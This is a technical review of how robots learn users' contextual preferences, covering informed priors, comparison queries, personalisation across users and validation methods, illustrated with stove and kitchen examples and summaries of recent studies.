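ASQ asks people to retry something they have already found difficult. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues published a successor that asks comparison questions instead. This method, mentioned earlier, uses the same diagnosis as ASQ to correct the robot's belief about the weights before the first question. The corrected belief is called the informed prior.

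The example below uses invented numbers. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

| Feature | Belief after the demonstrations | Diagnosis | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.6 ± 0.1 | Taught well | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to person | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Neglected | No weight favoured over another |
| Distance to apple | 0.2 ± 0.2 | Irrelevant | 0 ± 0.1 |

The language model judges each feature ten times, and how firmly the robot assumes a weight near zero for the apple depends on those judgments. If nine of the ten answers are "irrelevant", the robot assumes this slightly less firmly than if all ten are.

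If the user's true weight for distance to the person is 0.6, a robot that starts from 0.1 ± 0.1 needs several answers just to undo that belief. With the informed prior, a robot that chooses questions by information gain immediately asks about movements that differ in that distance.

The researchers simulated two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove, and tested every case in which the simulated user neglected one or two features. On average, the informed prior improved the normalised reward over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the user had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only discounted irrelevant features gained less, so much of the benefit came from forgetting the misleading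 lessons.

The robot also discards information about anything it wrongly identifies as neglected, which makes its choices worse until the user's answers replace that information.

The researchers also ran the movements on a real arm that carried a knife in a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife close to the cat after ten questions, while the informed prior kept the knife away. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, the two methods behaved similarly, probably because the available movements already included many directions.

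### Combining the prior with an explanation

Twelve other people, with an average age of 23.8, tested the comparison questions. The study varied whether the robot used the informed prior and whether it named the neglected feature. Each participant experienced all four combinations and answered 80 questions in total, choosing between simulated movements on a screen. The researchers again assigned the four goals. They also supplied the initial demonstrations from a simulated user and gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

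The prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount. Using both improved it further, and the interaction was significant (p = 0.002), so each helped more when the other was present. This makes sense because the prior leads the robot to select movements that differ in the neglected feature, and the explanation directs the user's attention to that difference. With only the explanation, the robot may ask someone to focus on the laptop while showing two movements that differ mostly in something else.

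| | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior only | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation only | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanation significantly reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer and understand. The informed prior had no effect on workload, presumably because users can't see it. People tended to rank the two versions with an explanation higher, but this difference wasn't significant.

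Some participants felt constrained by having to focus on one feature. One liked to balance the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature. The explanation did not make participants feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. In simulations where the user had neglected only one feature, the benefit of naming it peaked after a few questions and then declined, which suggests that the reservations about balancing were justified. The researchers propose widening the user's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but they don't yet know when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

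### Workload of comparisons and demonstrations

Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from their two studies, using only the conditions in which the robot named the feature. Both studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with scales from 0 to 100.

| Average rating | Comparisons | Demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
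| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Clicking on a movement is clearly less physical work than guiding an arm, but the other results are inconclusive. Based on the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference in overall workload runs from about 4 points in favour of demonstrations to 18 points in favour of comparisons. The groups were different people, and they did different amounts of teaching. Before each rating, one group answered 20 questions and the other gave six demonstrations, not counting practice.

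The result might also depend on how people demonstrate. In the study by Vanc and colleagues, a joystick was the least physically demanding of the three teaching methods, but participants rated its mental demand at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for guiding the arm by hand. For someone with weak arms, comparisons may therefore be a better alternative to hand guidance than a joystick, although no study has compared the two directly.

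### When context looks like neglect

Both studies by Merker and colleagues kept the context the same. The mug always held coffee, and keeping away from the laptop was always a goal. In a real kitchen, the distance from the stove may vary because the stove is sometimes off. A test based only on overall variation would misclassify this as neglect.

Suppose a user gives ten demonstrations, five with the stove hot and five with it off. In the reference distributions, the standard deviation is about 3 centimetres for people who attend to the distance and 15 centimetres for people who don't.

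| Stove | Distances (cm) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 48, 50, 51, 49, 52 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Off | 5, 20, 10, 45, 20 | 20 | 15.4 |
| All ten together | | 35 | 18.9 |

Taken together, the demonstrations look as if the user clearly neglected the distance to the stove, although the user controlled it very precisely whenever it mattered. ASQ would report uncertainty about this distance and then largely discount what the first ten demonstrations showed about it. The informed prior would discard the same information, including the five consistent examples beside the hot stove.

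The new answers might not fix the problem. If the stove is off when the robot asks, the user may show that any distance will do, and the robot could apply this to a hot stove. If the robot asks about both hot and cold stoves, the answers will seem to conflict, because a single weight for distance can't fit both.

The robot could avoid this mistake by measuring the variation separately within each context. This is an inference from how the methods work, and neither study tested it. In the example, the robot would find that the user had taught the distance well for a hot stove and that only the cold stove was unclear:

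| Hot stove | Stove off | Likely meaning | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance steady | Distance varies | Distance matters only when the stove is hot | Ask whether any distance is fine when it is off |
| Distance steady | Steady at a different distance | The preferred distance depends on heat | Keep both distances |
| Distance varies | Distance varies | Neglect or indifference | Ask whether distance matters, then how |

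An older method measures variation this way for a different purpose. Mronga and Kirchner (2020), in *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded ten demonstrations in each context, such as when tilting an object was allowed and when it wasn't. Their robot gives high priority to whatever stays constant within a context and low priority to whatever varies. It takes all variation to mean that the demonstrator has no preference, whereas ASQ would ask about it. A robot that combined both methods could ask about a feature only in the contexts where it varies.

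The variation can also depend on the stage of a task. A hand may take any route towards a socket but must line up precisely when it inserts the plug. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures variation separately at each stage. It uses 30 computer-generated demonstrations per task, probably far more than most people would be willing to give.

Splitting the demonstrations leaves fewer in each group. With five demonstrations in a group, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. This estimate is accurate enough for the example, where the two values differ almost tenfold, but a smaller difference could easily be due to chance. With many levels of heat, the robot could instead fit one curve of distance against heat and measure how far the demonstrations are from it.

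The calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues could also help. They would give all distances from a cold stove nearly the same value, so ignoring the distance would no longer look like neglect. But the robot would have to learn the effect of heat before it could use the feature for this test.

None of these checks works if the robot didn't record whether the stove was on. It could still point out that the user sometimes stayed far from the stove and sometimes came close, and ask why. If it did record whether the stove was on, it can ask a more precise question, such as "Does it matter how close I come to the stove when it's off?" The user can then answer "no" instead of giving three more demonstrations.

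## Reducing the number of answers each person must give

Most of the methods so far learn each user's preferences from scratch. If people's preferences are similar enough, a robot that has already worked in a thousand homes could start with a good guess about the next user's preferences and ask fewer questions. But the robot has to notice when someone departs from the common preference, as about half of the 12 participants did in the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues.

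### The cost of starting from scratch

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues told participants to expect a round of 100 questions to take 8 to 10 minutes, or 5 to 6 seconds per question. Ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions, so 50 per feature is a reasonable number to plan for. Three features then need 150 questions, which take about 12 to 15 minutes, and the few questions about overall preference add about another minute. These times are based on the study's instructions, not on measurements, and they leave out the practice round. With ten features, the same approach would take each member of the household 40 to 50 minutes.

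Sorting people into known groups would be much faster. The reviewer in that study found six groups for each feature. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four groups, so the robot needs at least three answers per feature, or nine for three features. If people never make mistakes, this takes less than a minute. If each answer is correct 90% of the time, all three answers for a feature are correct only 73% of the time. Asking each question three times and using the majority answer raises this to 92%, and the 27 questions still take less than three minutes.

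However, three answers select a description such as "the hotter, the further", which contains no distances, whereas the robot learns from the answers to the 150 questions how the value of each position changes with the context.

Sorting also fails for anyone who belongs to none of the groups. For example, someone who stores wine glasses on the stove and clears them away before cooking would want the hand to stay well away from a cold stove and care less about a hot one. The robot would probably still put them in one of the six groups, and repeating its questions would only raise the probability it assigns to the wrong one. Such people may be common, since the chance that the next person has a new variant is an estimated 33% to 42%, based on the study's counts.

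The robot can detect some of these errors by asking the person ten more questions and comparing the answers with the group's predictions. If members of a group answer as predicted 90% of the time, a true member would match six or fewer of the ten predictions only about 1% of the time. A person who matches that few probably needs the longer set of questions.

### Four ways to use other people's answers

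| Strategy | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | People agree, or the robot cannot ask anything | It fails the same people every time |
| A separate model for each person | Someone gives many answers or is unlike everyone else | It needs the most answers |
| A shared starting point, adjusted to each person | People give few answers and most are fairly typical | It adapts slowly to unusual people |
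| Shared features with personal weights | People care about the same things to different degrees | It cannot represent a concern that no feature captures |

Personalisation is more worthwhile when people disagree more. Suppose 60% of users want the robot to take a detour around a warm stove, 40% want the faster path, and everyone picks the option they want 90% of the time. A robot that always takes the detour matches 58% of their choices, while one that has learned what each person wants matches 90%. If everyone wanted the detour, both robots would match 90%, but the personalised one would have needed more answers to train. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) makes both points in general form.

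A shared starting point is a compromise between the first two strategies. Suppose that people want the hand to stay 40 cm from a hot stove on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm between people. To answer, a person places the hand where it should stop, and their answers vary around their true preference with a standard deviation of 20 cm. After n answers, the best estimate is:

estimate = k × (the person's own average) + (1 − k) × 40 cm, with k = n / (n + 4)

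The 4 is the variance of one person's answers divided by the variance between people, 20² / 10². The starting point is therefore worth four answers. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in centimetres:

| Answers from the person | Same distance for everyone | Own answers only | Adjusted starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
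| 100 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 |

With fewer than four answers, a separate model is worse than ignoring the person. The adjusted starting point is the most accurate on average in every row, but not for every person. If someone wants the hand to stay 80 cm away, the robot would keep it about 60 cm away after four answers, which is 20 cm too close. With these numbers, about one person in 12 would be better off after four answers if the robot used only that person's answers.

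### Tests with real and simulated people

The best evidence from real people is about which robot actions they find appropriate. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) predicts a person's rating from a shared model of the scene and personal factors learned from that person's other ratings. When the personal factors are still uncertain, the prediction depends mostly on the scene model.

In one existing data set, 444 people each gave an average of 21 ratings of household actions such as vacuuming or carrying warm food. Adding personal factors to the best scene model raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. In a second existing data set, 12 people each gave an average of 773 ratings of a robot's navigation, and the same addition raised the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.94. Accuracy improved fastest with the first few ratings.

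The researchers held back random ratings rather than all the ratings from certain people, so this test does not show how well the method works for a new user. The personal factors also include an offset for people who generally give high or low scores. The offset improves the predicted ratings but does not change which action the robot should choose.

A robot can also learn one reward function for each of a few groups of users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that alternates between assigning each user to the group whose function best explains their answers and retraining each group's function, mainly on its members' answers. In tests, 30 simulated users each labelled 50 or 100 short movements of simulated walking robots as good or bad. Using three or five groups generally satisfied users better than learning one function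 for everyone, learning a separate function for each user, or using either of two methods that learned a personal code for each user. The same was true for the least satisfied 30% of users, and the results largely held when errors altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

These simulated users were probably easier to group than real people. In the paper's clustering test, also with 30 users, the published scores imply that five groups captured about 98% of the variation in the users' weights, and almost nobody was an outlier. Grouping still has a practical advantage, because a manufacturer can test five versions of a robot's behaviour more thoroughly than 5,000. Kim and colleagues give the example of medical leg exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation and clinical evaluation.

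A starting point learned from earlier users can partly allow for people who differ from them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes such a method for a chatbot tutor. The method reserves part of its initial belief for people unlike any earlier user, and can fall back on learning from the current user alone. In a test where simulated students each made 24 choices between teaching styles, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss in answer quality compared with showing random pairs of styles. A robot could use the same safeguard, but nobody appears to have tested it with contextual feature queries.

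### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, developed their method for language models rather than robots. It scores a response y to a request x for person h as:

R(x, y, h) = w(h) · φ(x, y)

Everyone shares the same features φ, but each person h has their own weights w(h). First, a neural network learns the features and the raters' weights together from many people's comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous rater number. For a new user, the program then freezes the features and learns only that user's weights by ordinary logistic regression, which works with few answers.

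In the experiments, simulated raters liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The network had to discover useful features on its own. With ten answers from each of 500 new simulated raters, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. It adapted well with 30 answers per rater, and more answers helped only slightly.

The rater numbers were essential. When the researchers trained a network on everyone's answers without these numbers and then fitted its last layer to each new user, it did no better than a model with no personal adjustment. Pooling the answers had evidently removed the distinctions on which people differed. This is another reason for a robot manufacturer to record which answers came from the same person.

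For example, one shared feature might measure distance from the stove whenever it is on, and another might measure it only when the stove is hot. Someone who worries about any heat would give the first feature most of the weight. Learning two weights takes far fewer answers than learning a whole calibrated feature. But neither feature measures distance from a cold stove, so no pair of weights would suit the person with the wine glasses. The network could learn the missing feature only if the raters included people like that person.

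The number of raters matters as well as the number of answers, partly because a small group can easily miss a rare preference. If one person in 100 has a certain preference, a group of 12 raters has an 89% chance of including no one who has it. With 300 raters, the chance falls to about 5%.

Barreto and colleagues prove a more general result about the difference between a model's average error on the training answers and its average error across the whole population. With m raters who give n answers each, the difference is, with a chosen level of confidence, at most:

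[g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))] / (3m)

The errors lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is about 3.7 for 95% confidence. A is how much the error varies from answer to answer for the same person, and B is how much the average error varies between people. Since n divides only A, extra answers from the same raters cannot reduce the effect of B. Only more raters can. With A = 0.04 and B = 0.01, chosen here for illustration, the limits are:

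| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

If only ten people answer questions, collecting more answers from them will not noticeably improve the guarantee. For a fixed total number of answers, the limit is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. However, a robot needs several answers from each person to learn which preferences go together, so one answer each would be too few to learn personal weights. The formula is also a worst-case limit for one fixed model, and the actual difference may be much smaller. Still, it suggests that researchers studying stove preferences in the future would learn more about the population from 120 people who answer ten questions each than from 12 people who answer 100 each.

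### Sharing answers between contexts

A robot can also reuse a person's answers from one context in another. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this with nine healthy adults, six in an ankle experiment and six in an elbow experiment, with three in both. The ankle contexts were three walking speeds. The elbow contexts were five combinations of the weight lifted and the number of tiring arm curls done beforehand.

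In each exposure, participants tried one setting of the exoskeleton's assistance and rated it unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. From the second exposure in each context, they also compared it with the previous setting. The researchers then compared three ways of learning from the same recorded answers:

- **Independent:** Each context has its own model, which learns only from answers in that context.
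- **Pooled:** One model learns from the person's answers in all contexts, but context is not an input. A given setting therefore gets the same score at every walking speed.
- **Context-sharing:** One model takes both the setting and the context as inputs, and assumes that preferences in similar contexts are similar.

The researchers measured how well each model's scores correlated with a reference, which they estimated from all of the person's answers in that context.

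| With five exposures per context | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, context-sharing | 0.720 | 0.526 |
| Correlation, independent | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| Exposures per context for independent learning to match sharing | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Sharing's advantage over pooled learning in correlation | 0.076 | 0.134 |
| Better method for predicting held-back answers, sharing or pooled | Sharing | Pooled |

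Sharing would reduce the number of exposures by about nine across the three walking speeds and five across the five elbow contexts. For all six participants in each experiment, the correlation was higher under sharing than under independent learning. Sharing had mixed results against pooled learning. For the elbow, pooling estimated the person's preferences in each context less accurately than sharing did, but predicted their answers slightly better.

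The advantage shrank as people gave more answers, and in the elbow experiment independent learning had the higher correlation from 16 exposures onwards. This may be partly because each elbow reference was estimated from 26 exposures, so 20 exposures already supplied most of the same data. The references were estimates from models that learned each context separately. The comparison was also retrospective, so no participant used an exoskeleton that chose its settings this way.

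Sharing can do harm when preferences change abruptly. In simulations where the contexts had little in common, the context-sharing model did worse than independent learning. It calculates the similarity of two contexts from the difference between them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = e^(−(difference / ℓ)² / 2)

The simulations set ℓ to 0.5. With eight evenly spaced levels of stove heat, "off" and the lowest heat would have a similarity of 0.96, so the robot would predict almost the same preference for both. This would be wrong for someone who lets the robot pass close to a cold stove but wants it to stay far away whenever the stove is on. A robot could avoid this error by treating "off" as a separate context and sharing answers only among the levels where the stove is on.

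### The order in which to save questions

The first way to reduce the number of questions is to skip features that context doesn't affect, as the method of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues allows. If context affects two of five features, this reduces 250 questions to 100 and saves 12 to 15 minutes. It requires no data from other people. The robot could still check each skipped feature with a question or two, in case the user has overlooked an effect.

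Next, the robot can start from common preferences. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, so nobody knows how many contextual questions it would save. If it saved 20 answers for each of the two remaining features, the total would fall from 100 to 60, which would take about 5 to 6 minutes.

The robot should then ask mostly about choices on which people are known to differ. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), a study of screen designs, found that people split almost evenly on some pairs of designs and agreed almost unanimously on others. Like any question, one that splits people evenly is informative only if each person finds the choice easy. The robot should also ask a few questions on which almost everyone agrees, because unusual answers to those identify people who need a separate model.

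Finally, the robot should stop asking questions when further answers would no longer change its behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule weighs the information a question would provide against the burden of asking it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies this rule to robots that learn from both demonstrations and comparisons. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), questioning stopped close to the best point in tests with simulated users in four environments.

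But information about the weights isn't always useful, so *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) selects questions by their expected value, or how much the answer should improve what the robot does. This approach did better than the alternatives with fewer questions in a grid world, a driving simulator and a pushing task with a real robot.

In the two-path example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 per second. Path B takes three seconds longer than path A, so its time penalty is 0.3 or 0.6 higher.

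| Stove | Gain in stove value from path B | Best path if the penalty is 0.1 | Best path if the penalty is 0.2 | Value of knowing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hot | 0.8 | B | B | 0 |
| Warm | 0.4 | B | A | 0.05 per movement |

Beside the very hot stove, the robot should take path B whatever the answer, so it has no reason to ask. Beside the warm stove, it would choose path A without asking, because the average penalty for the detour is 0.45. Half of the time, the answer would lead it to switch to B and gain 0.1, so asking would gain 0.05 on average. That gain recurs every time the robot passes a warm stove, so it can justify a five-second question even though it is small. A robot that checked only the very hot stove before it stopped asking would never learn which path this user prefers beside a warm one.

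## Checking that the robot learned what the person meant

Only the person who taught a robot knows how far its hand should stay from a warm stove, and that person may answer differently tomorrow. This makes the preference harder to check than whether the robot put a cup on the table, which anyone can see. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues note that people's contextual preferences "lack ground truth definitions", which is why the participants themselves judged the learned features.

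Researchers have five substitutes for the missing answer key:

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Whether a method recovers a known reward function | Whether real people have such preferences or answer in that way |
| Goals assigned to participants | Whether real people can teach a known goal | Whether the method captures their own wishes, including indifference |
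| Ratings by the person who taught | Whether that person accepts the result | Whether they would accept it in situations they haven't seen |
| Answers held back from training | How well the robot predicts more choices of the same kind | Whether the questions covered the contexts that matter |
| Behaviour in new contexts | Whether the preference carries over | What happens in contexts that nobody tried |

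### Checks with a known answer

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of trials and measure the error exactly. They can also imitate some human failings. Those that Kim and colleagues used answered partly at random, made occasional mistakes and skipped some questions. But researchers choose these failings, and sometimes build the same ones into the learning method. In the simulations by Baek and colleagues, the learning method assumed the same amount of noise and the same threshold for a tie that the researchers used to generate the answers.

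Real people also care about things that the known reward function leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated clips of behaviour, with each clip's true score on the screen. In some comparisons, most chose the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. A simulated user would usually have chosen the higher-scoring one. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar scores, which simulated raters did not. Even so, training on human ratings instead of simulated ones made only a small difference to performance. A method that fails with simulated users will probably fail with real ones, but success with simulated users is weaker evidence that it will work with real ones.

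Researchers can assign participants a goal to teach the robot, as Merker and colleagues did in their studies. This lets them test the method with real people while still knowing what the robot should learn. Such studies can reveal confusing questions or lapses of attention, but not whether the method works for someone who wants something unusual.

### Ratings and blind choices

People who have taught a robot may rate it highly out of politeness, or because they are pleased that it changed at all. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues hid which version of a feature was which. They also included a negative statement, that the robot "does not understand how I would like the task to be completed", so that anyone who agreed with everything would contradict themselves.

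A stricter test is to have people choose between the learned setting and an altered one without knowing which is which. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight people make 12 comparisons while walking with a powered hip exoskeleton. Participants then compared the learned setting with an altered version, in random order, and their choices were consistent with what the program had learned. But the alterations were large, changing the peak torque by 2 newton metres when the original settings only ranged from 5 to 8. For the average preferred extension torque of 6.1, the alternatives would be 4.1 and 8.1, both outside that range. The participants' choices therefore show that the learned setting was roughly right, but a slightly different one might have been better.

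If a robot has learned to stay 40 cm from a hot stove, a useful test would include 30 and 50 cm as alternatives, as well as 10. Close alternatives are harder to tell apart, so the person has to choose several times. Someone with no preference would have only about a 3% chance of picking the learned distance five times in a row.

### Predicting held-back answers

Researchers can also withhold some of a person's answers, train the model on the rest and count how many of the withheld answers it predicts. Because people contradict themselves, even a perfect model won't predict them all.

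Suppose that someone who answers the same questions twice gives the same answer 82% of the time. Assume that each answer has the same chance p of matching what they really prefer, whichever option that is, and that a slip on one occasion doesn't make a slip on the other more likely. As in the earlier example, two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82, so p = 0.9

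Each answer has about a 90% chance of being right, so a perfect model would agree with about 90% of the answers. For the chatbot judgements mentioned earlier, a perfect model would agree with only about 85% of the clear preferences and 71% of the slight ones.

The ceiling on the model's accuracy also drops if some questions are harder than others. Someone who is certain about 64% of the questions and guesses the rest would repeat 82% of their answers too, but a perfect model would match only 82% of those answers. If a person misreads a question the same way both times, the two mistakes count as agreement.

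In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which robot actions they preferred in 1,800 pictured scenarios, and repeated 20 of the scenarios without telling them. They gave more weight in the overall results to people who answered more consistently. This reduces noise, but it gives less weight to anyone whose answers vary because of a circumstance that nobody recorded. For choices between two options, 20 repeats would also be too few to estimate how accurately a robot could predict a person's answers. If 16 of them matched, the highest possible accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

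How consistently people answer also depends on the question. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each scored 200 examples twice. They were generally less consistent on a question that involved how efficiently the robot should reach its goal.

Suppose a model predicts 25 of 30 held-back answers, or 83%. The 95% interval runs from about 66% to 93%, so the model is almost certainly better than guessing, but its true accuracy could be at the 90% ceiling or as low as two-thirds. With 250 correct out of 300, the interval would narrow to about 79% to 87%, which is below the ceiling, but 300 extra questions would take the person 25 to 30 minutes. It's quicker to test a simple rule, such as "the hotter, the further", on the same 30 answers. If the rule predicts 24 of them, there is little evidence that the robot has learned anything specific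 to this person.

Answers held back for testing must not be used to choose the model. Zhang and colleagues scored predictions under ten profile settings, picked the setting that scored best for each person and model, and compared that same score with the score without a profile. With one model, a participant's score was 57 without a profile, 42 to 47 with any single trait and 70 with the full profile. Reporting only the best setting makes profiles look more useful than they would be for a new user, because nobody would know in advance which setting to use.

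Random test questions can also have the same gaps as random training questions. If no test question compares two positions with the stove off, a model could score well without anyone having checked whether it ignores a cold stove.

### Packing again after the objects move

A preference that the robot has really learned should still work when the scene changes. Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026), in *Pack It My Way*, tested this with 12 people from a university, aged 19 to 40, who had moderate experience with robots. Each task had three steps:

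1. **Show:** The robot arm packed an object in a preset place.
2. **Correct:** The participant had the placement changed, once through a human expert and once through a voice agent.
3. **Generalise:** The researchers moved the two objects already in the container, and the robot packed the third again without help.

The human expert drove the arm remotely while the participant gave spoken guidance. The voice agent accepted one command from a fixed set, such as "3 cm to the right of Object 1". In both cases, the robot stored the correction as a direction and distance from the other objects.

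The participants had to place a soft object so that it protected a fragile object from a heavy one, pack objects tightly or loosely, and put an object near another of the same category. The objects all had the same shape and weight, so the researchers assigned these properties. They scored each placement from 0 to 1 and treated the two go-betweens as equivalent if the data showed that their average scores differed by less than 0.10.

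| Task | Equivalent after correction | Score after the move, expert | Score after the move, voice agent | Satisfaction with the robot's learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Not shown | No significant change | No significant change | Higher with voice agent |
| Compactness | Yes | Rose | Rose | No significant difference |
| Grouping | Yes | No significant change | Fell | No significant difference |

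The voice agent did well considering that participants gave it shorter instructions. Eight participants found the voice agent and the expert equally easy to use. Five thought the expert was more reliable, three thought the voice agent was, and four saw no difference, so the study doesn't establish which one people trust more.

The compactness scores rose although nobody had taught the robot anything new, which the researchers attribute to the new arrangement of the objects. Their compactness formula gives a higher score when the triangle between the three objects has a smaller area, so three objects in a straight line get a perfect score however far apart they are. The robot could also lose points for packing objects loosely when a participant had asked it to.

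Grouping shows how a robot can follow a correction exactly and still miss its purpose. The score is:

1 − distance to the related object / (distance to the related object + distance to the unrelated object)

Suppose the robot learns to pack an object 5 cm to the right of the related one, and the unrelated object is 15 cm away. This placement scores 0.75. If the unrelated object is later 5 cm away on the other side, the same placement scores only 0.5. The user wanted the related objects grouped together, but the robot learned only a position.

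Participants' satisfaction didn't match the scores. They were more satisfied with the voice agent on the protection task, even though the study had not shown it to be as good as the expert there, and the drop in grouping produced no significant difference in satisfaction. Either people missed the errors, or they cared about something the formulas don't measure.

The test changed the positions of the objects but not the circumstances behind the preference. To test whether the robot had learned the context, the researchers could have replaced the heavy object with a light one and checked whether the robot still used the soft object as protection.

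### Completing the task while ignoring the preference

A robot can also finish a task but ignore how the person wanted it done. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures task success and preference satisfaction separately, in a simulated benchmark with 312 tasks and 37 preferences. The preferences concern the robot's motion (such as moving slowly), its technique (such as holding a mug by the handle) or its choice of objects. Each attempt gets a preference score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which is always 0 if the task fails.

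The table shows results for π0.5, the strongest of six robot control models before any training on preferences. The last column divides satisfaction by task success to show how well successful attempts followed the preference.

| | Task success | Preference satisfaction | Satisfaction in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Before training, technique | 100% | 25.0% | 25% |
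| After training, familiar layouts, all preferences | 85.0% | 82.5% | 97% |
| After training, new layouts, all preferences | 37.5% | 28.4% | 76% |

Before training, the robot's satisfaction scores were so low that it could have reached them by earning the lowest mark above zero on every successful attempt. Training on demonstrations of the preferences helped greatly in familiar layouts. Satisfaction dropped in new layouts, mostly because the robot failed tasks. When it succeeded, it still followed the preference fairly well overall, but much less well when the preference was about which objects to choose (61%, down from 98%).

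Some of the benchmark's prompts describe a circumstance instead of stating the preference. For example, a prompt mentions that a mug has just come out of the microwave, and the robot should infer that it must use the handle. On such prompts, a robot trained only on preference tasks scored 43% for satisfaction, while one that also practised ordinary tasks scored 70%. But the benchmark starts from a fixed preference for each task, so these scores don't show whether the robot would still use only the handle once the mug had cooled. Another preference in the benchmark is to keep away from the stove, with no mention of heat.

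The researchers also surveyed 15 people, who rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 on average for plausibility in a real home and the demonstrations 9.11 for looking human. These ratings suggest that the benchmark is at least plausible, but the respondents didn't teach the robot their own preferences or judge whether a trained robot had followed them. The study didn't use a real robot, and it left out any preference that a program couldn't score automatically.

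### Including behaviour that the person would reject

Suppose a robot shows its user 30 movements, all well clear of a hot stove, and the user approves every one. A reward function that gives every movement a high score would also pass this test. The user also has to see movements that come too close to the stove, and the robot has to give those low scores.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that robot reward models need many more examples of bad behaviour. They checked whether three models that score videos of robots agreed with human evaluators. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of videos correctly when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% when it used tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl that it had been told not to touch, and all three models gave the video high scores. The researchers blame training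 data that consists mostly of successes. Describing failures to one of the models in words hardly helped, but showing it videos of failures, with low scores for the moments when things went wrong, improved its accuracy by about 10% even on the hardest tasks.

Tian and colleagues argue that a robot's estimate of its own uncertainty can't replace bad examples, because without them nobody can reliably measure how often a model approves of something it should reject. Even a few bad examples leave doubt. A robot that rejects ten out of ten unsafe movements could still approve up to 26% of such movements, at 95% confidence. With 30 out of 30, the limit falls to about 10%.

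Newer models still have this problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were good at identifying the most complete attempt, but none reliably detected when a robot lost progress. General-purpose models detected dropped objects far better than misplaced ones, which look like progress unless checked against the instruction. Such errors are rare in ordinary recordings, so the researchers had to look for them deliberately. None of the evaluators could report that the camera view was insufficient, which is a serious problem if the camera can't see whether a burner is on.

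These studies mostly concern failures that almost anyone would reject, but for a personal preference, the user has to decide which examples are bad. A simulation or pictures can show the unsafe movements without putting anyone at risk.

The examples should also include movements that the robot would choose. A robot looks for the highest score, so it tends towards movements that its reward function overrates. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that robots optimising a wrongly learned reward scored high on that reward but low on the true one.

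### Finding out what went wrong

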